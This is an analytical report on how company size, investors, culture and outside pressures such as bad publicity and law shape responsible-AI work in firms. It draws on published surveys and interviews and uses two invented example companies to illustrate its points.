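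Large companies also benefit because many RAI costs are fixed. A course that costs $100,000 to develop costs $2 per employee at a company of 50,000, but $2,000 per employee at a company of 50. *SCOR* (2025), a proposal for governing AI across networks of companies, similarly argues that large companies can sustain ethics boards and repeated audits, while smaller ones often struggle to afford them. It suggests that small companies in the same region or industry share an ethics board and start with simple checklists or modest annual audits. Sharing would make expertise cheaper, but the board could delay a member's launch only if that member had agreed to let it.

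Training has the same limitation. A trained engineer at Birch might notice sooner that the software ranks older applicants too low, but Birch might still ship it on time.

### Capacity and priority

A company's capacity is the responsible AI work that its expertise, tools and money allow it to do, whatever priority it gives that work. Suppose Alder is a small company whose reviewer can hold a release, and Birch is a very large one whose reviewer can't.

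| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 50 | 50,000 |
| RAI specialists | 1 | 25 |
| Specialists as a share of staff | 2% | 0.05% |
| AI systems | 1 | 500 |
| Systems per specialist | 1 | 20 |

Birch has more capacity. Its team can include a statistician, a lawyer and someone who knows the research on age discrimination, so it may find problems that Alder's only specialist would miss. But Alder devotes 40 times as large a share of its staff to RAI, and its specialist has time to examine every release.

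The share of staff exaggerates the difference in priority, though. If Alder matched Birch's 0.05%, it would have one person working on RAI for about an hour a week, which is too little to run a serious review. Alder may employ a full-time specialist partly because it is hard to hire someone for so few hours. Each company's response when a review threatens a launch is better evidence of its priorities.

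### The Australian index

The survey by Reuel and colleagues set a minimum revenue that excluded small companies. The *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), by the research firm Fifth Quadrant, compares organisations by size. The firm surveyed 418 people responsible for AI at Australian organisations, with sponsorship from the government's National AI Centre. It scored each organisation's responsible AI practices from 0 to 100, following the ten guardrails of Australia's voluntary AI safety standard. The average was 43, one point lower than the year before.

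| Comparison | Lower score | Higher score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 99 staff, against 1,000 or more | 40 | 47 | 7 |
| Less than four years of AI experience, against four or more | 42 | 54 | 12 |
| Very low-risk AI uses, against high-risk ones | 34 | 58 | 24 |

The gap between large and small organisations is the smallest of the three, and the estimate is imprecise. The scores have a standard deviation of about 20, judging by how many organisations fell into each of the index's four levels. With 100 organisations in each size group, the gap would have a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from two to twelve points.

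Differences between large and small firms may partly reflect their experience with AI, because many small firms have barely started using it. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), a survey of tax firms, more than two-thirds of those with up to three employees never used generative AI, compared with 39% of those with more than 11. Firms that don't use AI have none to review, and firms that started recently have had little time to learn from their mistakes.

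However, experience probably doesn't explain the whole gap in Australia. If experienced organisations average 54, the others 42 and all organisations 43, then only about one in twelve has four years of experience, or at most one in six after allowing for rounding. For experience alone to produce a seven-point gap, the share of experienced organisations would have to be 58 percentage points higher among large organisations than among small ones. A more plausible difference of 20 percentage points would explain only two or three of the seven points.

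The risk level of an organisation's AI uses could explain more of the gap between large and small organisations. Fifth Quadrant's high-risk uses include recruitment, legal compliance and personalised services for customers, and an organisation with thousands of employees is more likely to use AI for at least one of these. Average scores rise by six points from very low to low risk, by another six from low to moderate, and by twelve from moderate to high. If large organisations were typically one risk level higher than small ones, that alone could account for most of the gap.

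Size could still matter indirectly, since a company may have riskier uses of AI and longer experience with it because it is large. But the seven-point average is little help to a customer choosing between Alder's software and Birch's. The customer would need to compare large and small companies that use AI for the same purpose.

The index also found that organisations were much more confident than their practices seemed to justify. Some 58% were highly confident in their human control mechanisms, but only 23% had specific oversight and control measures in place. The gap for testing and monitoring was 33 percentage points. Only about a quarter of organisations required training for the people who develop or deploy AI, so the training that P9 described is far from routine.

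Some of this confidence is probably misplaced, but some may reflect checks that the survey missed. If the founder of a 30-person firm reads every AI-written letter before it goes out, the firm has human oversight, though the founder might not think of it as a "measure". *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Maturity in Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2026) describes RAI in such firms as typically pragmatic and based on principles, without formal oversight bodies. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of Kenyan and Nigerian businesses with fewer than 250 employees, found that people adapted their use of generative AI to limited time, direct accountability to clients and the need to keep some information private. They also routinely checked and repaired the AI's output, which a count of formal practices would largely miss.

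### What small companies can afford

Deng and colleagues conclude from six studies that start-ups find it harder than large technology companies to get support for responsible AI. In one of these studies (Crockett and others, 2021), people at small businesses and start-ups recognised that checking for bias was important, but could do little of it because of the pressure to survive.

A Finnish research group studied how developers dealt with ethics in practice. *Implementing Ethics in AI* (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2019) examined healthcare AI development at a time when developers had no formal methods for handling ethics. A 2020 study by Vakkuri and colleagues examined how people addressed ethical issues in start-up-like environments. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites their interviews as evidence of an "ethical deficit", including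 a disregard for professional ethics at some software companies.

*Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (Hopkins and Booth, 2021) gives the most detailed account of how a lack of money affects responsible AI. Hopkins and Booth interviewed 17 people, mostly at start-ups but also at two listed companies, a city government and a venture capital firm. Eleven of them worried about releasing a biased model, and the chief executive of one very small start-up called it the "biggest business concern". None had an effective method for evaluating fairness.

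One start-up with fewer than 15 employees trained its model on videos of dogs. Training the same model several times on the same data can produce versions with different faults, so large technology companies often train several and release the best. The start-up could afford to train only one. Retraining with new videos could unpredictably lower the model's performance, so the start-up put off adding more varied data until users' needs made it unavoidable. Hopkins and Booth point out that such caution can prolong the biases of a model in use. The start-up could keep full records of its models and data only because Google had given it free cloud credits.

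Another start-up, which recommended products to shoppers, considered promoting a more diverse range of brands. But many of those brands had messy data, and cleaning it would have cost too much for a company still trying to enter the market. The team kept to a small set of familiar brands, so smaller brands lost out, even if the team cared about fairness.

The best-resourced company in Hopkins and Booth's study spent more than six months of engineering time on complying with the GDPR, and ended up handling its data better in general, whereas most of the other interviewees said that privacy law had hardly affected their work. But Hopkins and Booth also found that individuals outside the large technology companies generally had more power to make decisions, although they had less money to carry them out.

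### Investors, prototypes and trust

A start-up's investors can discourage RAI work without objecting to it. Winecoff and Watkins (2022), in *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage American start-ups. One had trained a model on more varied data so that it would work for more people. This lowered the model's measured accuracy, and the company lost credibility compared with competitors who had used more uniform data. Another felt pressure to report accuracy of at least 90%, and described how a company could raise its figure without improving the model, by counting an answer as correct if it is among the model's top five guesses instead of its top three.

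Some entrepreneurs avoided this pressure by choosing their investors. One, who had already refused requests from clients, looked for investors who would accept losing some revenue for the sake of shared values. Others preferred crowdfunding, which gave investors less direct control. But one of them acknowledged that being able to turn down money is a luxury. Winecoff and Watkins note that female, Black and Latino founders raise less money than others, and so probably have fewer investors to choose from.

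P7, who worked at a hiring company with 10 to 100 employees, told Wang and colleagues that start-ups had more room for responsible AI principles when they weren't raising money. P7 and P1, who worked at a similarly small healthcare company, had also used outside grants to pay for longer fairness projects. A small company's priorities may therefore change within months, depending on when it next needs investors.

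Companies may also be tempted to put off RAI while their product is still a prototype with few users. Several of the entrepreneurs hoped to build their ethical values into their products one day but had made little progress. Waiting can be reasonable because most prototypes never harm anyone, but the choice of training data may be hard to reverse after launch. One start-up in Hopkins and Booth's study thought it was "too early" to track versions of its models and data. Without those records, it could be hard to find the source of a bias later.

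The need to win trust, however, can give start-ups more reason to prioritise responsible AI. A large company can often rely on its name, but a start-up has to earn its customers' trust. P7 said that the company wouldn't get customers unless it earned the trust of underserved communities, and of small businesses that couldn't risk using biased hiring systems. Some of the entrepreneurs Winecoff and Watkins interviewed also thought that fair algorithms had market value, because the algorithms had to work for international clients and diverse users. But a start-up whose customers only ask for a high accuracy figure has less reason to test whether its model is equally accurate for everyone.

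### A survey of AI start-ups

*Ethical AI Development* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022) surveyed 225 AI start-ups in early 2021, mostly in North America and Europe. The start-ups in the usable sample averaged 36 employees, and 58% had ethical AI principles. It reports principles at about 75% of start-ups with more than 50 employees and 60% of smaller ones. These figures can't all describe the same set of companies, because the overall share of 58% is lower than the share in either group.

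The researchers also ran regressions in which having fewer than 11 employees made almost no difference to whether a start-up had principles. This is weak evidence against an effect of size, because the method largely guarantees the result. Before running the regressions, they matched and weighted the start-ups so that those with and without principles were similar in size, which would have removed most of any relationship between size and principles.

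Start-ups that shared data with a large technology firm were 23 percentage points more likely to have principles, and those that had devoted resources to the GDPR or deleted data because of it were 24 points more likely. The technology firms may have passed on their own standards, or chosen partners that already had principles. Either way, a small company may depend on a large one for some of its RAI capacity.

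The survey also covered what the start-ups had given up, which is a much closer measure of priority. Because of their principles, 23% had turned down business, 21% had stopped using some training data and 7% had dismissed an employee. Large companies sometimes turn down business too, as Microsoft, Amazon and IBM did in 2020 when they backed away from selling facial recognition to the police. But those sales were a tiny part of their revenue, whereas one customer might provide a fifth of a start-up's income. Turning down business is therefore stronger evidence of a company's priorities when the company is small.

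*The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024) reports a larger round of the survey, with 376 responses. Start-ups with ethical principles did not tend to raise more money, but those that took costly steps, such as dropping data or turning down business, did. Investors may have rewarded these start-ups, or the start-ups may have been able to afford such steps because they were doing well. The survey also fits P9's contrast, at least weakly, since 36% of start-ups had sought expert advice and 24% had offered training in unconscious bias.

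Only 6% of the start-ups responded in 2021 and 8% in the later round. Start-ups that had thought about ethics were probably more likely to respond, so the share with principles is likely lower among start-ups in general.

### Obstacles inside large companies

A large company can have a dedicated team and still not listen to it. Ali and colleagues studied technology and consulting firms with about 6,000 to hundreds of thousands of employees, where the people working on ethics described three main barriers.

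**Product launches took priority.** Product managers controlled the time and budget, and leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when changing it would mean rushed work or a delay. One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president would defend the team when it got in the way of a launch.

Ethics was also hard to quantify. Companies judged teams by measures such as revenue or monthly users, and promotions depended on those measures. An intern at a company that made its money from user engagement had to look for proof that the company would lose more by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it, but he never saw evidence that strong while he was there. When ethics staff recommended fairness tools, engineers asked what score they had to reach, and often there was no clear answer.

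The third barrier was frequent reorganisation. Ethics staff had little formal authority, so they relied on knowing which engineers and managers would help them. A reorganisation could suddenly break up those relationships. The same intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what earlier projects had tried. This weakens P9's argument, because a company can retain its trained staff for years and still lose much of the benefit if it keeps moving them around.

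Ali and colleagues didn't study small companies, so they can't show that size causes these barriers. Start-ups also rush to launch, and their investors like simple numbers too. Reorganisation and the number of products are more clearly problems of large companies. Academics had repeatedly criticised one director's part of his company for racial bias in its algorithms, but he said he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team. He also said that a small team couldn't keep auditing everything the company made.

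P5, who worked for a manufacturer with more than 50,000 employees, told Wang and colleagues that an RAI team's authority was limited: "We're not in the business of saying 'stop.'" The team compromised so that others would not ignore it. P11 and P13 also worked at companies of that size, and all three said that RAI teams had too much work and too few resources.

A small company can avoid some of these problems. P7 said that one person's wish to do RAI work can be enough if the company is small and its leaders agree on their mission. If Alder had only 50 people, the reviewer could explain the problem to the founder and have the release put on hold within hours. But united leaders could decide to ship just as quickly, and the reviewer would have nobody else to appeal to. Founders also tend to have a lasting influence on their companies, so an early decision either way may matter for years.

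The interviews by Wang and colleagues don't suggest that large companies give responsible AI more priority than small ones. Ten participants said that it ultimately came second to the product and financial success, including four of the eight at companies with more than 50,000 employees and two of the four at companies with 10 to 100. These groups are far too small to rule out a difference.

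## Why is a company's culture hard to change once it is established?

A company's culture is hard to change mainly because so much comes to depend on it. The company hires people who suit its culture, customers and colleagues plan around it, and an employee who departs from it alone usually ends up worse off. The evidence for these explanations is uneven, and most of it comes from research on start-ups, airlines and laboratory games, not on responsible AI. There is some reason for optimism, because in a study of young technology companies in Silicon Valley, more than half had changed at least part of their founder's approach to employment, typically within about six years. However, the companies that changed most also lost the most staff.

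### The comparison with DNA

The four participants who told Wang and colleagues about their company's "DNA" may not all have meant that its culture was hard to change. Someone who says fairness is in the company's DNA may also be boasting. Three of the four worked at small firms, where the founder may still interview every recruit, so "DNA" might mean little more than that the founder cares about fairness.

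A company's culture resembles DNA in that it takes shape early and newcomers copy it from the people already there. But a company's habits can differ from one team to the next, whereas an organism has nearly the same DNA in every cell. A culture also lasts only as long as people keep acting on it, while DNA persists without anyone's effort. If managers at Birch, the invented company that shipped on time despite its reviewer's finding, stopped rewarding punctual launches, employees would eventually notice. Explaining why a culture lasts therefore means explaining why people keep behaving the same way.

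Talk of DNA can also encourage the idea that ethics depends on people's character. Nine of the 16 participants mentioned individuals being "good" when discussing why companies adopt RAI. P8 warned that good intentions can cause problems, because an enthusiast may start measuring fairness with a definition the company has already rejected. A company that believes it has good DNA may see less need for expertise, or for a reviewer who can hold a release.

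### What founders leave behind

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in *Social Structure and Organizations* (1965) that organisations keep features from the period when their kind first appeared. *Social structure and the founding of organizations*, an essay in his 1986 selected papers, uses the example of urban construction, whose system of specialised craft workers, subcontractors and craft unions developed in European cities before the industrial revolution. Stinchcombe thought this system had lasted partly because it suits building work and partly because of tradition and vested interests.

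In the same way, software companies may have inherited the habit of releasing a product early and fixing it later. This made sense when a typical fault was a crash that users would notice and report. A model that ranks older applicants too low doesn't crash, and the applicants never see the ranking. Birch still puts the problem on its list of bugs to fix in the next version.

Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001), in *Labor Pains*, looked for founders' influence inside individual companies. They studied 101 young high-technology firms in Silicon Valley, asking founders what model of organisation they had had in mind at the start, and asking each current chief executive about the model at the time of the interview. The researchers sorted the answers on three points:

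- why employees stay: a family-like bond with the company, interesting work, or money
- how the company selects them: skills for the immediate task, long-term potential, or fit with the culture
- what keeps the work on track: colleagues, professional standards, formal procedures, or the boss's direct supervision

The most common combination among founders, at 34%, was interesting work, immediate skills and control by colleagues. The researchers then compared annual employee turnover, which averaged 13%, with the number of points on which the founder and the chief executive differed. Their simplest equation gives these figures for a typical firm.

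| Points changed since founding | Annual staff turnover |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7% |
| One | 10.6% |
| Two | 15.3% |
| Three | 20.9% |

The difference in turnover between no changes and three is about 14 percentage points, not the 3.92 that Baron and colleagues report. Their equation predicts the square root of turnover, which starts at 2.594 and rises by 0.660 for each change. Three changes therefore give 2.594 + 1.98, or 4.574, which squares to a turnover of 20.9%, compared with 6.7% for no changes. The researchers got 3.92 by squaring the 1.98 on its own.

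The link was nearly as strong after controlling for factors such as a firm's age, its size and whether it had replaced its chief executive. Most of those who left seem to have been long-serving employees. For each point that had changed, the share of staff with at least five years' service was about 4.6 percentage points lower. Among the 54 companies with sufficient data, those with higher turnover also had slower revenue growth.

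Suppose Alder's founder recruited engineers by promising that nobody would have to ship a product they thought unfair. A new chief executive then abolishes the reviewer's veto to speed up launches. The engineers who joined because of the promise have the most reason to leave, and they are also the ones who remember why the veto existed. A company that changes a good culture for the worse can therefore also lose the staff who understand the reasons for its rules.

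Only 44% of the firms had kept their founder's model on all three points, so these results don't support the idea that the model is permanent. The figure was 57% where a founder was still chief executive and 23% where someone else had taken over. Some of the apparent changes are probably misclassifications, because the researchers had to sort loose descriptions into categories, and two people may describe the same company differently. The researchers also couldn't tell exactly when a firm had changed its model, so in some cases high turnover may have prompted the change. They called their findings on the effects of change "suggestive, not definitive".

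In a follow-up study, *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) dealt with the problem of timing by measuring any change of model before recording which companies failed. They tracked companies from the same project until June 2001. Changing the model roughly tripled the rate of failure. If 10% of unchanged companies failed over a given period, about 27% of the changed ones would. Appointing an outsider as chief executive had no appreciable effect on failure.

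This suggests that employees can adjust to a new leader more easily than to new terms of employment. But the analysis included only 28 failures among 154 companies, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A company in trouble may also be more likely both to change its model and to fail.

### Hiring people who fit

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider offered a different explanation in a 1987 address, *The People Make the Place*. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, summarise it as a cycle of attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to organisations that seem to suit them, organisations choose applicants who resemble their existing staff, and those who don't fit leave. Over time the staff become more alike, so the organisation keeps behaving in the same way.

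Small differences in who leaves and who is hired can gradually reduce the number of employees who would object to an unfair launch, even if nobody has decided to get rid of them. Suppose 30 of Birch's 100 engineers would object. Each year 20% of them leave because nobody listens to them, compared with 10% of the other engineers. Birch replaces everyone who leaves, but its interviewers favour people who talk about speed, so only 20% of recruits would object. After five years, the number of engineers who would object has fallen from 30 to 18, and it eventually settles at about 11.

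Research on personality supports parts of this cycle. *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?* measured organisations several times and found that the people within them became more alike, to varying degrees, with selection contributing most. Two other tests gave Schneider less support. *Do People Make the Place?* found that people with job offers from two organisations had similar psychological needs whichever one they chose, except for their need for achievement. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* found no relationship between similarity of personality and whether people left.

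The evidence is therefore strongest for hiring. If the same is true of attitudes to RAI, Birch's interview questions may matter more than the departure of frustrated engineers. But these studies measured personality, and people with similar personalities can disagree about fairness. In the multi-round study, people became alike most strongly in extraversion, which has no obvious bearing on whether someone would delay a launch.

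### Reliability and the risk of reorganising

Michael Hannan had earlier developed a more general theory with the sociologist John Freeman, which they set out in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984). It doesn't depend on employees being alike. Kelly and Amburgey (1991), in *Organizational Inertia and Momentum*, explain the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Customers, investors and employees favour organisations that perform reliably and can account for their decisions.
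2. To do this, an organisation needs stable routines and formal goals.
3. Those routines make it harder to change, partly because some members benefit from keeping things as they are.
4. Changing something fundamental makes the organisation less reliable for a while, and so more likely to fail.

As a result, the organisations that survive tend to be those that resist change. Hannan and Freeman expected resistance to be strongest in an organisation's core features: its stated goals, forms of authority, main technology and marketing strategy. Other features are easier to change because changing them doesn't call into question what the organisation is or interrupt its work.

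On this view, Birch could publish AI principles or add a training course fairly easily. Giving the fairness reviewer a veto would be harder, because it would change who has authority over a launch and could upset customers who had planned around the date. This is another reason why companies might adopt policies more readily than they change their practices. The view also suggests that a veto would be hard to remove once customers and staff relied on it, as they may at Alder.

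Hannan and Freeman defined an organisation's inertia relative to how fast its environment changes. A company that takes two years to introduce a new kind of review might count as flexible in an industry whose products change every decade, but it would be slow in AI, where it might replace the model under review several times before the process was ready.

The evidence for the theory is mixed. Kelly and Amburgey studied whether American airlines broadened or narrowed the range of markets they served between 1962 and 1985, a period that included the government's deregulation of fares and routes in 1978. Airlines were no more likely to make such changes after deregulation, and those that did were no more likely to fail. The second result clearly counts against the theory. Kelly and Amburgey thought the first did too, because they took the theory to imply that a shock would lead more airlines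 to change. But an industry that barely responds to deregulation could equally be called inert.

They also describe two earlier studies of failure. Two out of four kinds of core change were associated with a higher risk of failure among voluntary organisations in Toronto, as were three out of eight among savings and loan associations in California. In two Toronto studies, older organisations were more likely to make core changes, although the theory predicts that they should be less likely. In 2006, Hannan and colleagues listed 13 studies of the effects of core changes and noted that most of the researchers had interpreted their own results as supporting the theory.

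Fundamental change is therefore dangerous in some cases and harmless in others. None of these studies measured the risk of giving a fairness reviewer a veto, and a three-week delay is a much smaller disruption than entering a new market. An executive would need better evidence than these studies to reject a veto as a danger to the company.

### What colleagues expect of one another

People may also keep to a culture because each of them expects the others to. David Kreps, an economist at Stanford, developed a similar explanation in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990). An employment contract can't cover every situation because nobody can foresee them all, so employees have to trust their managers to handle the rest fairly. A simple principle helps because employees can use it to predict what managers will do and judge whether managers have followed it.

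A company may then follow the principle even where it works badly, since exceptions make it harder for people to know what to expect. Birch's principle might be that products ship on the announced date. Sales staff rely on it when they make promises to customers, and engineers when they plan their work. If Birch delayed one launch for the sake of fairness, both groups might start to doubt other dates.

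Employees can also stay silent because they expect their colleagues to. Suppose that raising a concern about a launch is worth 10p − 4 to an employee, where p is the share of colleagues who also raise concerns. The benefit, 10p, increases with p because managers are more likely to act on a concern that several people share. The 4 is subtracted for lost time and an irritated manager. Staying silent is worth 0, so speaking up is worthwhile only if p is above 0.4.

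At Birch, 10% of employees speak up on principle, whatever the consequences for them. For everyone else, speaking up would be worth 10 × 0.1 − 4, or −3, so they say nothing. The table shows what happens if Birch runs a course on raising concerns or makes the consequences of raising them less severe.

| Situation | p | Value of speaking up | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0.1 | −3 | Most employees stay silent |
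| A modest course | 0.3 | −1 | New speakers regret it, and p falls back to 0.1 |
| A more effective course | 0.5 | 1 | Silent colleagues gain by joining in, and p rises |
| No course, but the cost falls from 4 to 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Speaking up pays at once, and p rises |

The modest course triples the number of people who speak up, so a survey a week later would make it look like a success, but the effect would be gone within a year. After two or three such courses, managers might reasonably but wrongly conclude that nothing could change the culture. Making it easier to speak up works better in this example because it lowers the threshold from 0.4 to 0.05. Birch could do this by automatically sending every review finding to a manager outside the product team, so that nobody had to make a fuss.

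The same reasoning explains how a good culture can last and how it can collapse. If 90% of Alder's staff speak up, speaking up is worth 5, and a few silent recruits make little difference. But if Alder publicly punished someone for objecting, and staff came to believe that fewer than 40% of their colleagues would still speak up, most of them would do better to keep quiet. Staff decide based on what they think their colleagues will do, even if they are wrong. If half of Birch's employees were willing to speak but everyone thought only a tenth were, they would stay silent, and publishing the true figure might be enough to change that.

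This example assumes that nearly everyone has as much to gain and lose by speaking up as everyone else. In a real company, some people risk much less than others, so p could settle somewhere in the middle, and even a modest course might have some lasting effect.

### A merger in the laboratory

An experiment shows how much trouble shared habits can cause even when nobody disagrees about values. In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, Weber and Camerer (2003) set up laboratory "firms" of one manager and one employee, who each had the same 16 office photographs. The manager described eight of them for the employee to pick out in the right order, and faster pairs earned more. Early descriptions were long, but over 20 rounds each pair developed its own shorthand, and the time they needed fell from about four minutes to less than one.

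The researchers then merged pairs of firms, so that a manager had to direct an employee who had learned a different shorthand, and performance fell. Participants had overestimated how well the merged firms would do, and they blamed the decline on people from the other firm instead of on the clash between two ways of working.

Weber and Camerer compare this with the 1998 merger of the carmakers Daimler-Benz and Chrysler. Shareholders in both companies overwhelmingly approved it, but its results were disappointing, especially at Chrysler.

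Something similar could happen if Alder bought Birch. At Alder, "flagged" means a release has to wait, while at Birch it means someone has added the problem to a list. A Birch engineer ships a flagged model in good faith. Alder's reviewer concludes that people from Birch are reckless, and the engineer thinks the reviewer should have said clearly that the release was on hold. If they blame each other's character, they may never discover that they use the word differently.

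The laboratory cultures developed over only 20 rounds, and participants had no careers to protect, so the experiment can't show how long the problems would last in a real company. A shorthand for photographs is also easier to replace than an assumption people have held for ten years. A merged company would have to deal with both, so the experiment may understate the difficulty.

### What executives say about their own cultures

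Most executives want a better culture than their company has. John Graham, Jillian Grennan, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 1,348 North American executives and interviewed others for *Corporate Culture: Evidence from the Field* (2022). More than half of those surveyed considered culture one of the top three influences on their company's value, and 92% believed that improving their culture would increase that value. Only 16% said their culture was where it should be.

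If a better culture is worth money but rare, that is only weak evidence that it is hard to achieve. Most executives would also agree that better marketing would make their company more valuable, and few would call their marketing perfect. The executives may have wanted a better culture without putting much time or money into getting one.

Their answers about acquisitions are more informative because they involved a trade-off. About 54% said they would walk away from a company whose culture didn't match their own, and about a third would want a lower price. They apparently expected the other company's culture to be hard to change after the purchase. They were warier than the participants in the merger experiment, who had been too optimistic. But the acquisitions were hypothetical, and executives may be less cautious when they have found a company they want to buy.

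Graham and colleagues also concluded that norms, or how people behave day to day, matter as much for a company's success as its stated values. A company can quickly rewrite its statement of values, but changing its norms requires thousands of employees to act differently. The survey covered culture in general, so it doesn't show how many of these executives, if any, had RAI in mind.

### Turnover in responsible AI teams

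People trying to change a company's approach to RAI may leave before they succeed. Three participants in Wang and colleagues' study mentioned burnout. Seven said that RAI work often falls to people from marginalised groups, and Wang and colleagues add that much of this work is voluntary and does little for the careers of those who do it. In the earlier example, these employees would lose more than 4 each time they spoke up.

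Much of an RAI specialist's influence comes from personal relationships. P11 described how resistant colleagues "warm up" to someone who has been thoughtful and easy to work with over time, including by following up on emails. P5 said that a few individuals had spent "a lot of social capital" on RAI. P12's team tried to keep its fairness measurements ready so that other teams wouldn't have to wait. When a specialist leaves, a successor can take over the measurements but has to earn the goodwill again. Specialists who stay can also have to rebuild goodwill after reorganisations, which Ali and colleagues described at large companies.

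Turnover does particular damage to a small team. Suppose Birch hires five RAI specialists and 13% of them leave each year, the average rate among the companies that Baron and colleagues studied. After four years, each specialist has a 57% chance of still being there, and the chance that all five have left is about 1%. If turnover is 26%, those chances are 30% and about 17%. Once all five have left, nobody on the team remembers why Birch adopted a particular test, or which product manager tried to avoid it.

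The risk of losing everyone is higher than these figures, because they assume that people leave independently of one another. RAI specialists often have no second RAI team to move to, so one bad manager could drive several of them out of the company in the same year. Engineers who switch teams to get away from a manager stay in the company, where their old colleagues can still ask them questions.

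### Subcultures and budgets

Schein recognised that one company can contain several cultures, so it can be misleading to speak of "the culture" of a company. Birch's security team, for example, might routinely stop launches because of a serious breach years ago, while its fairness reviewer can only write to the product manager. Birch's employees would then be used to delays for security, but not for fairness. That should make change easier, because the reviewer would be asking for a power that the security team already has.

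Differences within a company can also keep good practices from spreading. Half of the participants Wang and colleagues interviewed said that RAI staff needed to make colleagues aware of their work, partly because they worked in separate teams. An RAI team can have strong shared habits that product developers don't know about. The Silicon Valley research provides little evidence about such differences because Baron and colleagues relied on one chief executive's description of each company, which may be adequate for a start-up with 50 employees but not for a company with 50,000.

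Blaming culture can also disguise a decision about money. If Birch's chief executive refuses to pay for a second reviewer and says that Birch has always moved fast, a budget decision sounds like something nobody can change. Wang and colleagues' interviews give some reason to doubt such explanations. P5, P7 and P12 described economic pressures that had led to company-wide hiring pauses. P5 said that people had more to do, so it was "easier for things to fall through the cracks". Five participants said that more resources had been available when the economy was good. If culture changes slowly, it can't easily explain why RAI work grows and shrinks with the economy.

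Birch could find out which explanation is right by paying for the second reviewer and giving both reviewers the authority to hold a release. If the reviewers began delaying unfair releases within a few months, the main obstacle was probably a lack of staff and authority. If they had the time and authority to delay releases but never did, because they too assumed that launch dates were fixed, culture would be the better explanation. It is easier to start by changing the budget, since Birch's employees can at least find out who approved it.

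## What has changed companies' priorities in practice?

Practitioners mostly credit bad publicity, law, customers and money with raising the priority of responsible AI. Since about 2023, many companies have also turned it from voluntary work into jobs and routine tests, although the teams doing it still lack staff and time. These gains took years, but Twitter dismissed most of its AI ethics team eight days after it changed owners. Priorities can therefore change much faster than we would expect if culture fixed them, though the assumptions behind them may have changed less.

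### Formal roles and routine tests

Studies published between 2019 and 2022 often described developers who had not considered fairness or explainability part of their work until a researcher asked. According to the review by Deng and colleagues, many had never tested a model for fairness. Those who had were usually reacting to a public incident or acting on their own initiative. In studies since 2023, practitioners more often describe in-house test procedures, specialised job titles, and bias checks while a team is still deciding what to build. For some, good documentation now counts towards their performance targets.

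Part of this change may come from whom the researchers interviewed, since some of the recent studies recruited fairness specialists. If 10% of companies tested routinely for fairness in both 2020 and 2024, researchers who interviewed ordinary engineers in 2020 would hear about routine testing from roughly one in ten. Researchers who interviewed fairness specialists in 2024 would hear about it from nearly all of them, because companies that don't test rarely employ such specialists.

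Emmanuelle Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. The practitioners saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important, whether or not they had much experience of RAI work. This is the best evidence of change in the review, but it shows only what 26 people perceived. By the second interviews, they were also three years further into their careers and ChatGPT had come out, so they may have been hearing more about AI ethics from the news than from their managers.

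The new roles and checklists are artifacts in Schein's terms, and a company can add them without changing what its employees take for granted. Some of the evidence concerns more than artifacts. In a study included in the review, Voria and colleagues found that fairness testing had become "habitual" for some developers, especially when their organisations helped them learn the tools. Performance targets also change what a company rewards, which is part of culture as defined here. But none of this shows that a product manager at Birch, the invented company that shipped on time despite its reviewer's finding, would face consequences for ignoring a test result.

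The persistent shortages suggest that the change has been mostly procedural. Deng and colleagues found some improvement in staffing in studies from 2024 and 2025, but RAI teams remained much smaller than the teams building the models, and product teams still set their deadlines and budgets. Practitioners feared that their work was turning into box-ticking. The review cites Vaast's study for both this fear and the growth in RAI roles, so the two may be happening at once.

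A lack of money was also the most frequent complaint among the 11 people interviewed in Switzerland in mid-2024 for *Mapping and Mitigating the Pains of Responsible Artificial Intelligence Implementation* (Viganò, Hauser and colleagues, 2025). Companies often had no dedicated budget for responsible AI, and responsibility for it was scattered across legal, IT and other departments. One interviewee said a business manager who badly wanted a project to go ahead might look for ways around the checks. Several interviewees worked for firms that sell ethics or compliance advice, so they had some interest in finding that companies spend too little, but they had also seen more companies than most employees do.

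### Failures, executives and customers

Six of the 16 participants in the study by Wang and colleagues kept a list of other companies' public failures ready to use in arguments with coworkers. One participant, P15, called this "the most effective thing". A few took their examples from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports that some practitioners took a similar approach in 2019, asking questions in meetings such as what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a product.

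Such a failure could change a company's decision without changing its culture. Suppose Birch's product manager thinks there is a 1% chance that the age problem will become a scandal costing $20 million. The expected cost is $200,000, so a delay costing $500,000 doesn't seem worthwhile. Then a newspaper exposes a rival's hiring software, and the manager raises the estimate to 5%. The expected cost is now $1 million, so Birch delays the launch. A year later the story has faded and the estimate is back at 1%, so by the same reasoning Birch ships the next flawed version on time.

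Fear of bad publicity can also discourage companies from doing RAI work publicly. P12's company was working on RAI but avoided anything visible because journalists might criticise the attempt. Good publicity seemed to matter much less. The one clear exception was an organisation that, according to a participant, tried to live up to a public ethics award it had received.

Executives' personal experiences are a less predictable influence. One participant's chief executive went to FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, and came back inspired. P16 said that executives also worry about their own reputations. But P8 had seen that executives may hold back because they don't want to set a precedent that people will hold them to later, or because an earlier RAI project disappointed them. A company that depends on one executive's interest in RAI can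 lose that interest when the executive leaves.

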